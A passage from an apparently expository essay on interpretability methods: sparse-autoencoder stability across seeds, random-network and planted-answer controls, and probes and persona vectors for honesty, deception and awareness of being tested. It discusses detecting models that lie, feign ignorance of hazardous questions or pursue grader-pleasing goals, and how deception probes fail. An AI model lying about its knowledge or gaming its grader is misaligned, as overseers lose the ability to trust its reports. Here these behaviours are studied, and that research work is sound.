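Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this second explanation. The unstable features in one dictionary lie mostly within a limited part of activation space (a subspace), and the subspace from one run captures the unstable features of other runs almost as well as its own. They then built an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.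 So real features can look unstable because too many of them share too few dimensions.

This shows that the explanation is possible, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it covers every unstable feature in a real model. By their measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the activations have, which is more than 450 dimensions in GPT-2. The figure for stable features is 80%. It is useful to know that different runs agree on the unstable features' subspace, but it is far too large for anyone to give it a useful label.

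### When agreement between seeds is weak evidence

Very small dictionaries can agree almost completely across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) classified the steps a model takes when it reasons at length, such as checking a result or backtracking. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained an SAE with only 15 features. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched.

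This is strong evidence that the 15 categories don't depend on the seed, but it isn't evidence that there are 15 kinds of reasoning step. Venhoff and colleagues say that the dictionary size sets the number of reasoning mechanisms they expect. They tried sizes from 5 to 50 and chose between them partly by how clear and distinct a language model judged the categories to be. With a different size, the categories might be just as consistent across seeds but differ from these 15.

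But a small dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained L1 SAEs with 512 features on small networks that solve equations from physics, and only 1–2% of the features matched across seeds at the 0.7 threshold. This may be partly because 15–28% of the dictionary was active on each input, much more than in a typical SAE. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement when more features were active. Patil and colleagues argue that the physical effects of their features are stable even though the features themselves are not. But they compared different physics networks, not SAEs with different seeds, so their evidence doesn't show whether the effects are stable across seeds.

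Even perfect agreement between seeds is limited evidence that a dictionary is correct, as the coloured shapes show. With nine directions and an L1 penalty, the dictionary of combinations has the lowest loss. If training succeeds, every seed will produce "red square" and none will produce "red", although the activations are sums of colours and shapes. The runs agree because they share the same penalty. Churchland similarly objected that observers with the same built-in assumptions can agree and all be wrong. The high stability of L1 SAEs is therefore not in itself a reason to trust them more than TopK SAEs, which also reconstruct the activations more accurately.

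Repeating a run with a different seed tests only whether a feature is an accident of the starting values, and a feature can fail this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a network with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. But a researcher who suspects that the penalty or the dictionary size produced the feature has to vary those too.

### Deception, sycophancy and refusal

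If features differ this much in their chance of reappearing, the average for a dictionary is a poor guide to any particular one. A researcher interested in a model's goals needs to know whether features labelled "deception" or "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear) reappear. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, report results for whole dictionaries, sorted by how often features are active or what kind of label they have, but not for these concepts. Judging by their findings, a deception feature could be more stable because the concept is abstract rather than a matter of spelling, or less stable because deception is probably rare in the training text. GPT-2 and Pythia 160M are also too small to provide much evidence about deception in current models.

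Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, provide some evidence about refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction for Google's Gemma 2 9B by subtracting the average activation for harmful requests it accepted from the average for those it refused. Then they ranked about 16,000 features in a published SAE by how closely each pointed in that direction, and kept the top 800. They did this with three different samples of prompts. Of the features selected, 671 were on all three lists, 131 were on two, and 125 were on only one.

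Three random lists would have had only about two features in common, so the agreement is impressive. But Luo and colleagues used the same SAE every time, so its directions were fixed, and the rankings could differ only because the refusal direction shifted slightly between samples. The result shows that their method for finding refusal features is robust to the choice of prompts. It doesn't show whether an SAE trained with another seed would contain the same 671 features.

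The difference matters because a researcher can also keep trying seeds until one produces the feature she is looking for. If each training run has a 10% chance of producing a misleading "grader" feature, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), so she should report how many she tried.

### What is a feature, if it depends on the seed?

These results bear on an older hope of using SAEs to list all the features in a model. Researchers quoted by Paulo and Belrose thought such a list might make it possible to check a claim such as "this model will never lie". The list can be complete only if there is one correct way to divide a network into features.

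A realist holds that there are true features to find, and that SAEs find them imperfectly. The stable features support this view to some extent, because at least half of a TopK dictionary reappears in almost every run. Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial dataset also supports it, because the dataset contains true features that the SAEs fail to find individually, so instability doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree with each other less is harder for a realist to explain, because they should agree more if SAEs were getting closer to the true features.

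Barez and colleagues also describe a theoretical obstacle. They explain that training reliably recovers a true dictionary only if its directions are close enough to perpendicular. Otherwise, different combinations of features can produce the same activation. They think this condition probably fails in large language models. Some researchers have retrained a language model together with its SAE so that the directions meet the condition. That may be a good way to build a more interpretable model, but it changes the network, so it cannot show how to divide the original one.

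The pragmatic view is that a dictionary is one of many useful ways to divide up activations. Paulo and Belrose favour this view, as do Leask and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues recommend describing SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition". The view fits the evidence on dictionary size well and also suits engineering, where researchers can combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained them further. This produced a more stable dictionary of the same size that explained nearly as much variance.

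But a pragmatist has to give up some arguments about a model's goals. She cannot say that a model has no deceptive aims because its dictionary contains no feature for deception, since another equally valid dictionary might contain one. She also cannot treat the presence of a "grader" feature as a plain fact about the model. She can still say that a given direction predicts certain behaviour, or that changing it changes the output, because those claims don't depend on the direction being a basic unit.

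The third possibility is that the subspace is real but the individual directions within it are partly arbitrary. This seems the best-supported explanation for the unstable features, although the subspace is large and the explanation may not cover them all. If it is correct, two dictionaries can have quite different features for deception and still carry the same information about it, so comparing features one by one would underestimate how much the dictionaries agree.

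A better test would compare the conclusions a researcher draws from each dictionary. She could train ten SAEs with different seeds, use the same rule in each to choose the group of features that best separates known lies from honest answers, and then apply all ten groups to new transcripts. If they all flag the same transcripts, her result doesn't depend on the seed, even if no feature appears in all ten dictionaries. If only half of them flag a transcript, her verdict on it depends on which seed she used.

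## Control experiments with random networks and planted answers

Ten SAEs that flag the same transcripts could all be making the same mistake. The obvious check is to try a method on a case with a known answer, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features. So researchers tend to trust an SAE if its features look sensible, which usually means close to what they expected. The sociologist Harry Collins found physicists in a similar position when he studied the early search for gravitational waves.

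### The experimenter's regress

In 1969, Joseph Weber reported that gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, were shaking large aluminium bars in his laboratories. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. This did not settle the matter, because a detector that finds nothing may be a bad one. A good detector gives the right result, but physicists disagreed about what that was and needed a good detector to find out. In his book *Changing Order*, Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

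Collins thought that experiments alone could not resolve the circularity. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten places him among sociologists who look for social influences on all scientific beliefs, not just false ones. In Collins's account, the physicists reached agreement partly by judging one another's competence and reputation.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had a better method, calibration. They fed short pulses of energy into their bars to check whether they could detect them. They detected the pulses, and their analysis was much better at finding them than Weber's. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his analysis would suit better. But the critics also tried his analysis on their own data and still found no waves.

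Collins did not accept that calibration ends the regress. The artificial pulse stands in for a wave that nobody has seen, so the physicists had to assume that the two were alike in the ways that mattered. He was right that this is an auxiliary assumption, but the physicists could examine it without first deciding whether Weber had found waves, for instance by varying the analysis, so it did not restart the regress.

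One of Weber's mistakes provided another kind of check. He reported that his detector and another group's had registered events at the same moments. But the two groups had recorded the time differently, and the events were about four hours apart. No wave could have caused these coincidences, so his procedure must have been able to produce them without one.

### How thermometers improved without a standard

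Early thermometer makers had no known true temperatures to calibrate against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they made progress through what he calls epistemic iteration. Scientists use an imperfect standard to develop a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. People originally judged heat by touch. They accepted instruments containing a fluid that expands when heated because these mostly agreed with touch, but later they trusted the instrument when the two disagreed.

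In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested which fluid worked best in thermometers by comparing thermometers of the same kind with one another, so he did not need to know the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This counted against mercury, but it could not prove that air expands evenly, because all the air thermometers might have shared an error.

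Training SAEs with different seeds is like Regnault's test of whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. For interpretability to progress as thermometry did, researchers must also be able to use results from later methods to override the judgement that a feature looks sensible.

### SAEs trained on random networks

One way to test that judgement is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It compared the trained models with copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers, and with the same models before training. It also tested the trained models on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

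A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, Heap and colleagues marked tokens in other texts, sometimes where the feature was active and sometimes where it was not. They then asked a language model to judge from the label which markings were correct.

| Network | Label scores | Tokens that activate a typical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | More varied in later layers |
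| Random weights | Close to the trained network's, especially in larger models | One or a few |
| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | Many, with no clear pattern |

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlap, so training the network improves the label scores very little. The features themselves differ, though. Most features in the random networks respond to one particular token, which makes them easy to describe. Only the trained networks have features that respond to many different tokens and still fit their labels well.

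One feature from a random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something. If the feature had come from a trained network, a researcher looking for signs of power-seeking might have examined it.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2, using a slightly different score that measures how well a language model can predict from the label whether a passage activates the feature. The SAEs trained on random weights could still achieve high scores, but most of the stable features had disappeared, so only the comparison between seeds showed that the network was untrained. In the trained network, label scores and stability partly agreed, since perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones.

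### What a random network still contains

It would be wrong to conclude that the features found in random networks are imaginary. Heap and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose an input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of concept strengths that are mostly zero, each column of $D$ is the direction of one concept, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

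$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The result is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths $z$, but the directions are now the columns of $WD$. A random layer therefore passes on this structure from its input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments with toy data and word vectors, small random networks with such a step appeared to preserve the structure and perhaps strengthen it.

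In ordinary text, a token such as "tasks" always enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can find a direction for it whether or not the network has been trained. The noise condition removes this regularity, and the label scores fall to near chance. This shows that the labelling method doesn't find good labels for everything. A high score is evidence that a feature tracks something in the text, but not that the network learned to compute it.

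Comparisons between trained and random networks also give different results in different settings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and another study in which SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. They suggest that the meaningful concepts in chess may be less sparse than those in language, and so less likely to be preserved in a random network.

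### Controls inside the SAE

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one control they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder patterns. In a third, "soft-frozen" control, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

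They compared the SAEs on four measures: reconstruction, label scores, how well a single feature could identify a concept such as the topic of a news story, and whether swapping features could change one fact without disturbing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there. The table gives their summary figures.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
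|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score (chance is 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept (chance is 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are less damaging than they look because the soft-frozen directions are far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the control has a lot of room to learn. SAEs with fully fixed decoder directions or encoder patterns explained only about 0.6 of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing, although they still did nearly as well at identifying concepts.

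Korznikov and colleagues show that the usual measures do not reliably distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one. Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds might work better. If two soft-frozen SAEs started from unrelated random values and each moved a direction towards the same concept, the similarity between the two directions would be only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. They would not count as the same feature under Gerasimov and colleagues' threshold of 0.7.

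### Data with known features

Researchers can run a method on a random network to check whether it reports structure that isn't there. To check whether it misses real structure, they need to plant a known answer, as Weber's critics did with their test pulses.

Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When every planted feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, the TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance.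 The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all common ones.

This is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. The SAEs missed the rare features even with the correct settings, so they might also miss a rare feature that researchers are looking for, such as one for deception.

How far the result applies to real networks depends on whether the planted problem is easier or harder than the natural one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it is easier, because their features occur independently. But it may be harder in another respect, because their features are also very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical similarity of 0.1, so if 20 features are equally active, the other 19 disturb the reading of each one by about $\sqrt{19} \times 0.1$, or 44% of its strength. For 160 random directions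 in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same calculation gives 26%.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a larger artificial dataset in which features are correlated and some are special cases of others. They regard it as a minimum standard. The data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by design, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real language model. They found that SAEs with a more flexible encoder, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activations better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features.

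Researchers can also use data like these to check the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on this dataset with three spoiled ones, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. It also includes an "oracle" that uses the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 features that an SAE of this size should learn. If a benchmark rated the shuffled SAE as highly as the oracle, researchers could tell that it was unreliable without judging which features look sensible.

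A planted answer can also lead to a method that works only when the answer is known. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial dataset, the 20 features that shared a single plane came out differently with each seed. They managed to recover these features partially as follows:

1. Select activations for which exactly one unstable feature is active.
2. Subtract the rebuilt activation from the original to find the error.
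3. Add the unstable feature's direction to the error, which gives an estimate of the planted direction.
4. Sort the estimates into as many clusters as there are planted features in the plane, and use the centre of each cluster as a new direction.

The last step requires the number of planted features. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a real network, so Gerasimov and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic and not as a practical way to train SAEs. It does show that the activations still contained information about individual features, even though the SAEs had failed to separate them.

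### Networks with known circuits

To test circuit descriptions, researchers need a network that performs a known computation. The tool Tracr translates a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that findings about such networks may not generalise to ones that have learned from data.

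Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, try to narrow this gap by training networks to contain a chosen circuit. They train each network to pass the intervention test that Méloux and colleagues used to match algorithms to networks, and to give the same output when parts outside the circuit are changed. The resulting networks keep the original Tracr circuits but are more realistic. One has a version of the circuit for completing sentences with an indirect object.

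The extra rule gives each network a definite answer to find, but it also removes one of the main difficulties with natural networks. In GPT-2, backup heads can take over when researchers disable the name movers, and small networks trained on XOR contain many circuits that work equally well. A search method could do well on InterpBench because nothing outside the planted circuit matters, and then report one of several working circuits in a natural network as the only one. If the planted circuit is easier to find, failure on these benchmarks is therefore more informative than success.

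### Correcting the first standard or repeating it

Some of this work does resemble epistemic iteration. Researchers began by trusting features with good labels, then found from random networks that a good label doesn't show that a network has learned anything. They therefore added other measures, such as how many different tokens activate a feature and how often it recurs with other seeds, which they could also check on random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features most likely to recur, the average label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, even though they had not selected for it. Scores fell slightly on two other measures, which test how selectively a classifier's predictions change when features are removed. These measures agree only partly, as early thermometers did, so researchers can use each to find faults in the others.

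The clearest case of measurements showing that a sensible label was wrong comes from the study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers could check labels against every possible sum, so they did not need a language model to interpret the features.

Other practices only repeat the researcher's starting assumption. If a researcher adjusts her SAE until she likes its feature labels, the quality of the labels is no longer evidence for the SAE. The same problem arises if she adjusts a method until it beats one particular random control. Artificial data made of sparse sums of directions can reveal a bad SAE, but an SAE's success on this data does not support the hypothesis that real activations have this form, because the researcher built that form into the data.

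### Which control does a goal hypothesis need?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "responses" in its brain because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance results. The paper recommends testing every interpretability claim against a suitable control, but considers a fully random network a weak one. Alternatives include randomising only one part of the network, shuffling the labels in the data, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These controls can take little computation. If a trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomised versions of itself, the probability of such a result by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%.

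The right control depends on the rival explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method finds a feature that fits the label "grader" in 90% of models that are trying to please their grader, 75% of models that are only trying to help the user, and 5% of random networks. The likelihood ratio in favor of the grader-pleasing goal is 18 against random networks but only 1.2 against helpful models. The first ratio would be misleading as evidence about a working coding model, because nobody seriously suspects that such a model is a random network.

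A checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning would be a better control. If it already has the same "grader" feature, the feature alone is not evidence that training with a grader gave the model a new goal. If the feature appears only afterwards, the model may still have learned about graders in order to help its users. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare the model with similarly trained models whose goals they have good independent reason to believe they know. This is why some researchers deliberately train hidden behaviours into models.

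## Probes trained on contrasting examples

A researcher training a probe names a property first and then looks for a direction to match, whereas with an SAE she finds the direction first and names it afterwards. If the property is honesty, she collects texts that differ in honesty and compares the model's activations on them. She has to use her hypothesis to choose these texts, since she can't collect dishonest ones without deciding what counts as dishonest, but choosing them this way could also guarantee the result.

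### From pairs of texts to a direction

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. A direction that stands for a character trait is known as a persona vector. They built theirs as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers.
2. Qwen answered each one under five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest.
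3. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, giving $a_i$ for the altruistic answer in pair $i$ and $b_i$ for the selfish one, and took the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - b_i).$$

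A researcher reads the trait from a new activation by computing its dot product with $v$, and steers the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations. When Sun and Zhang added three times $v$, Qwen gave away an average of $55 out of $100 in a game, up from $15.

A researcher can also fit a classifier to the two groups, which accounts for the activations varying more in some directions than in others. The resulting direction can be very different from the difference of means. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question or make up an answer, and found an angle of 63 degrees between the two directions.

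Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's produces a direction whatever the examples are. Suppose a researcher divides 100 texts into two groups of 50 by tossing a coin. If each of the $d$ entries of an activation varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averages of two groups of $n$ texts will be about $\sigma\sqrt{2d/n}$ apart. With $d = 4096$ and $n = 50$, that is $12.8\sigma$, while the texts within each group vary by only about $\sigma$ along that direction. The direction therefore separates the 100 texts perfectly, even though the groups were chosen at random. The entries of real activations are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it doesn't disappear.

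The researcher can catch this mistake by testing the "heads" direction on texts held back from training, where it does no better than chance. This test won't help if the two groups differ in some property other than the one she had in mind.

### Honesty and tone

Suppose the honest texts she wrote are also blunter than the dishonest ones. In each pair, the activations differ by 0.2 along a direction for honesty and by 0.6 along a perpendicular direction for tone. The difference of means is $(0.2, 0.6)$, with length $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.36} \approx 0.63$, so its cosine similarities are

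$$\frac{0.2}{0.63} \approx 0.32 \text{ with honesty}, \qquad \frac{0.6}{0.63} \approx 0.95 \text{ with tone}.$$

She calls this an honesty probe, and it separates her training pairs well. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen honest text above a randomly chosen dishonest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks the two texts backwards. If the probe's scores in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, and the honest group's average is $g$ higher, the AUROC is $\Phi(g / 0.28)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

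| New texts | Difference in honesty and tone | Gap along the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest texts are blunter, as in training | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Both groups have the same tone | (0.2, 0) | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Dishonest texts are blunter | (0.2, −0.6) | −0.51 | 0.04 |

If the network did not represent honesty at all, the difference between the means would be $(0, 0.6)$, and the AUROC on texts like those in training would still be 0.98. That score is therefore almost no evidence that the network represents honesty. Fitting a classifier instead of subtracting the means does not solve this problem, because bluntness predicts the right answer in every training pair.

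### Control tasks

Well before researchers used probes to detect lies, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the network or learns the task itself. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only predict these tags by memorising them. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the part-of-speech tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. Because it could memorise so many random tags, its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them.

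*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to control tasks because they give a word the same tag every time, unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

For a deception probe, the more serious limitation of random labels is that they can expose memorising but not a confusion between honesty and tone. The probe in the example would fail to learn random labels and so pass the test. A better control tests the specific alternative the researcher suspects. Kazei suspected that probes might be detecting features of the question instead of the model's own state, and compared them with classifiers that saw only those features, such as the question's words and subject. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the best of these classifiers by about 3 percentage points at most,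 which is within the noise. A probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up beat them by 7.4 points in the same model and by 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B.

Passing such a control shows that the information is in the activations, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

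### A search for knowledge without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to remove the researcher's labels altogether. They took yes-or-no questions and gave the model each one with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtracted the average activation for each answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not dominate. Then they trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising

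$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the other term penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features besides truth would behave this way. Their probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not.

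In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the question satisfies the same condition. Let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Both terms are then zero for every question, so a perfect score doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for mentions of animals.

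They also showed that this happens in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and with many seeds it identified the added word perfectly. When they inserted a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, the probe predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent.

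Burns and colleagues replaced an assumption about labels with one about which feature would stand out, but which feature stands out depends on the prompt. The Alice experiment is the more troubling one for anyone studying goals, because a model could represent its user's or grader's beliefs more prominently than the truth.

### How much depends on the wording

The wording of the examples matters just as much for probes that do use labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68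 degrees.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether scores for awareness of being tested rise or fall with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël could obtain a correlation between score and size anywhere from −0.99 to +0.94 by changing the wording. Noël then took the pairs from one of those studies and swapped the two members of each pair at random, so that the resulting direction had nothing to do with testing. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The models may still represent being tested, as Noël stresses, but a score from a single wording is poor evidence of it.

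Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions accounts for 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes perform. They infer that there are several kinds of deception and that each needs its own probe. Matching the probe to the kind of deception improved performance by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for one general probe, but they picked the matches after seeing the results.

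### Transfer to other lies

The best check on the examples is to freeze the trained probe and test it on data made independently, or at least differently. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in which lie detectors had learned to detect negation instead of truth. Such a probe can score below chance on new statements, as the honesty probe does when the tone is reversed.

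How much a test on new data shows about a probe depends on what changed from the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. It separated lies from honest answers perfectly every time, which rules out a probe that only detects a subject such as geography. But every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. As *Rift* acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the game.

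von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed a harder test for eight earlier probes. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it, which a probe can pass by recognising the prompt. They then placed true and false answers under the same character's prompt. In a separate compliance test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where high scores mean that a probe ranks true answers above false ones.

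| What the probe's training examples contrast | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, before a true fact | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-plays with a reason to tell the truth or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
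| True and false statements, some under orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row themselves, using cases where obeying the prompt meant giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 when true and false answers shared a prompt is better evidence, because it wasn't trained on the characters in that test. But the researchers expect to find more confusions of this kind. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for particular confusions, but only 0.17 when true and false answers shared a prompt.

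These scores also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even when a user has asked it to play a flat-earther. They chose this definition because false answers can mislead users regardless of why the model gives them. Someone who doesn't count role-play as lying would want a different probe.

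### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Al Zami and colleagues compared lies with identically worded honest answers, using Liars' Bench, a collection of about 73,000 lies and honest responses from four open models. In its hardest part, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, even though earlier questioning showed that it knows. Other models' evaluators could not tell from the reply whether it was a lie, because "I do not know the answer" is true or false depending on what the model knows.

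One persona direction was computed by subtracting a model's average activation in honest roles from its average in deceptive roles that deny knowledge they have. On Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 88% of the lies in this part of the benchmark and only about 6% of the honest answers, a likelihood ratio of about 14. But most of the honest answers claimed to know something. The direction flagged 95% of the honest answers that denied knowledge, which gives a ratio of 0.93. It had picked up the wording of a denial and did not help distinguish false denials from true ones.

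Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, their three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions (0.73). They also built a "knowledge direction" by writing the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. This direction scored 0.79 on Llama. It also beat random directions on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test. These results are fairly good evidence that the direction detects something beyond wording, though perhaps not knowledge, because a simple text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time.

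The persona directions had some use elsewhere. Probes trained on a single Llama dataset fell from 0.98 to an average of 0.73 on other datasets. A broader persona direction, which used no examples from the benchmark, reached 0.92, although the same method failed on Qwen. Even so, with a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies on any model. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, a detector that caught 47% of lies at that threshold would raise about 21 false alarms for every lie it found.

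### Steering what a model says and what it does

Steering with a persona vector is a stronger test than reading from it, because the model has to behave differently, but the researcher must choose which behaviour to measure. Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in games where another player had betrayed the model. As they increased the steering, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving, while in several games its choices became less forgiving. The steered model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent the other player a cautious amount, about $30. The vector seems to have captured forgiving language better than forgiving behaviour.

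A rating alone would not have shown this. GPT-4.1-mini gave the ratings and had also selected the examples for the vector, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge may be circular. The amounts of money are better evidence because they don't depend on what the rater thinks forgiveness sounds like.

Failing to find a vector for a trait is weak evidence that a model lacks the trait, because the standard method requires answers that display it and the model may refuse to give any. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers could use a vector from a related model to recover a direction that the standard method had missed.

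### What a successful transfer shows about a goal

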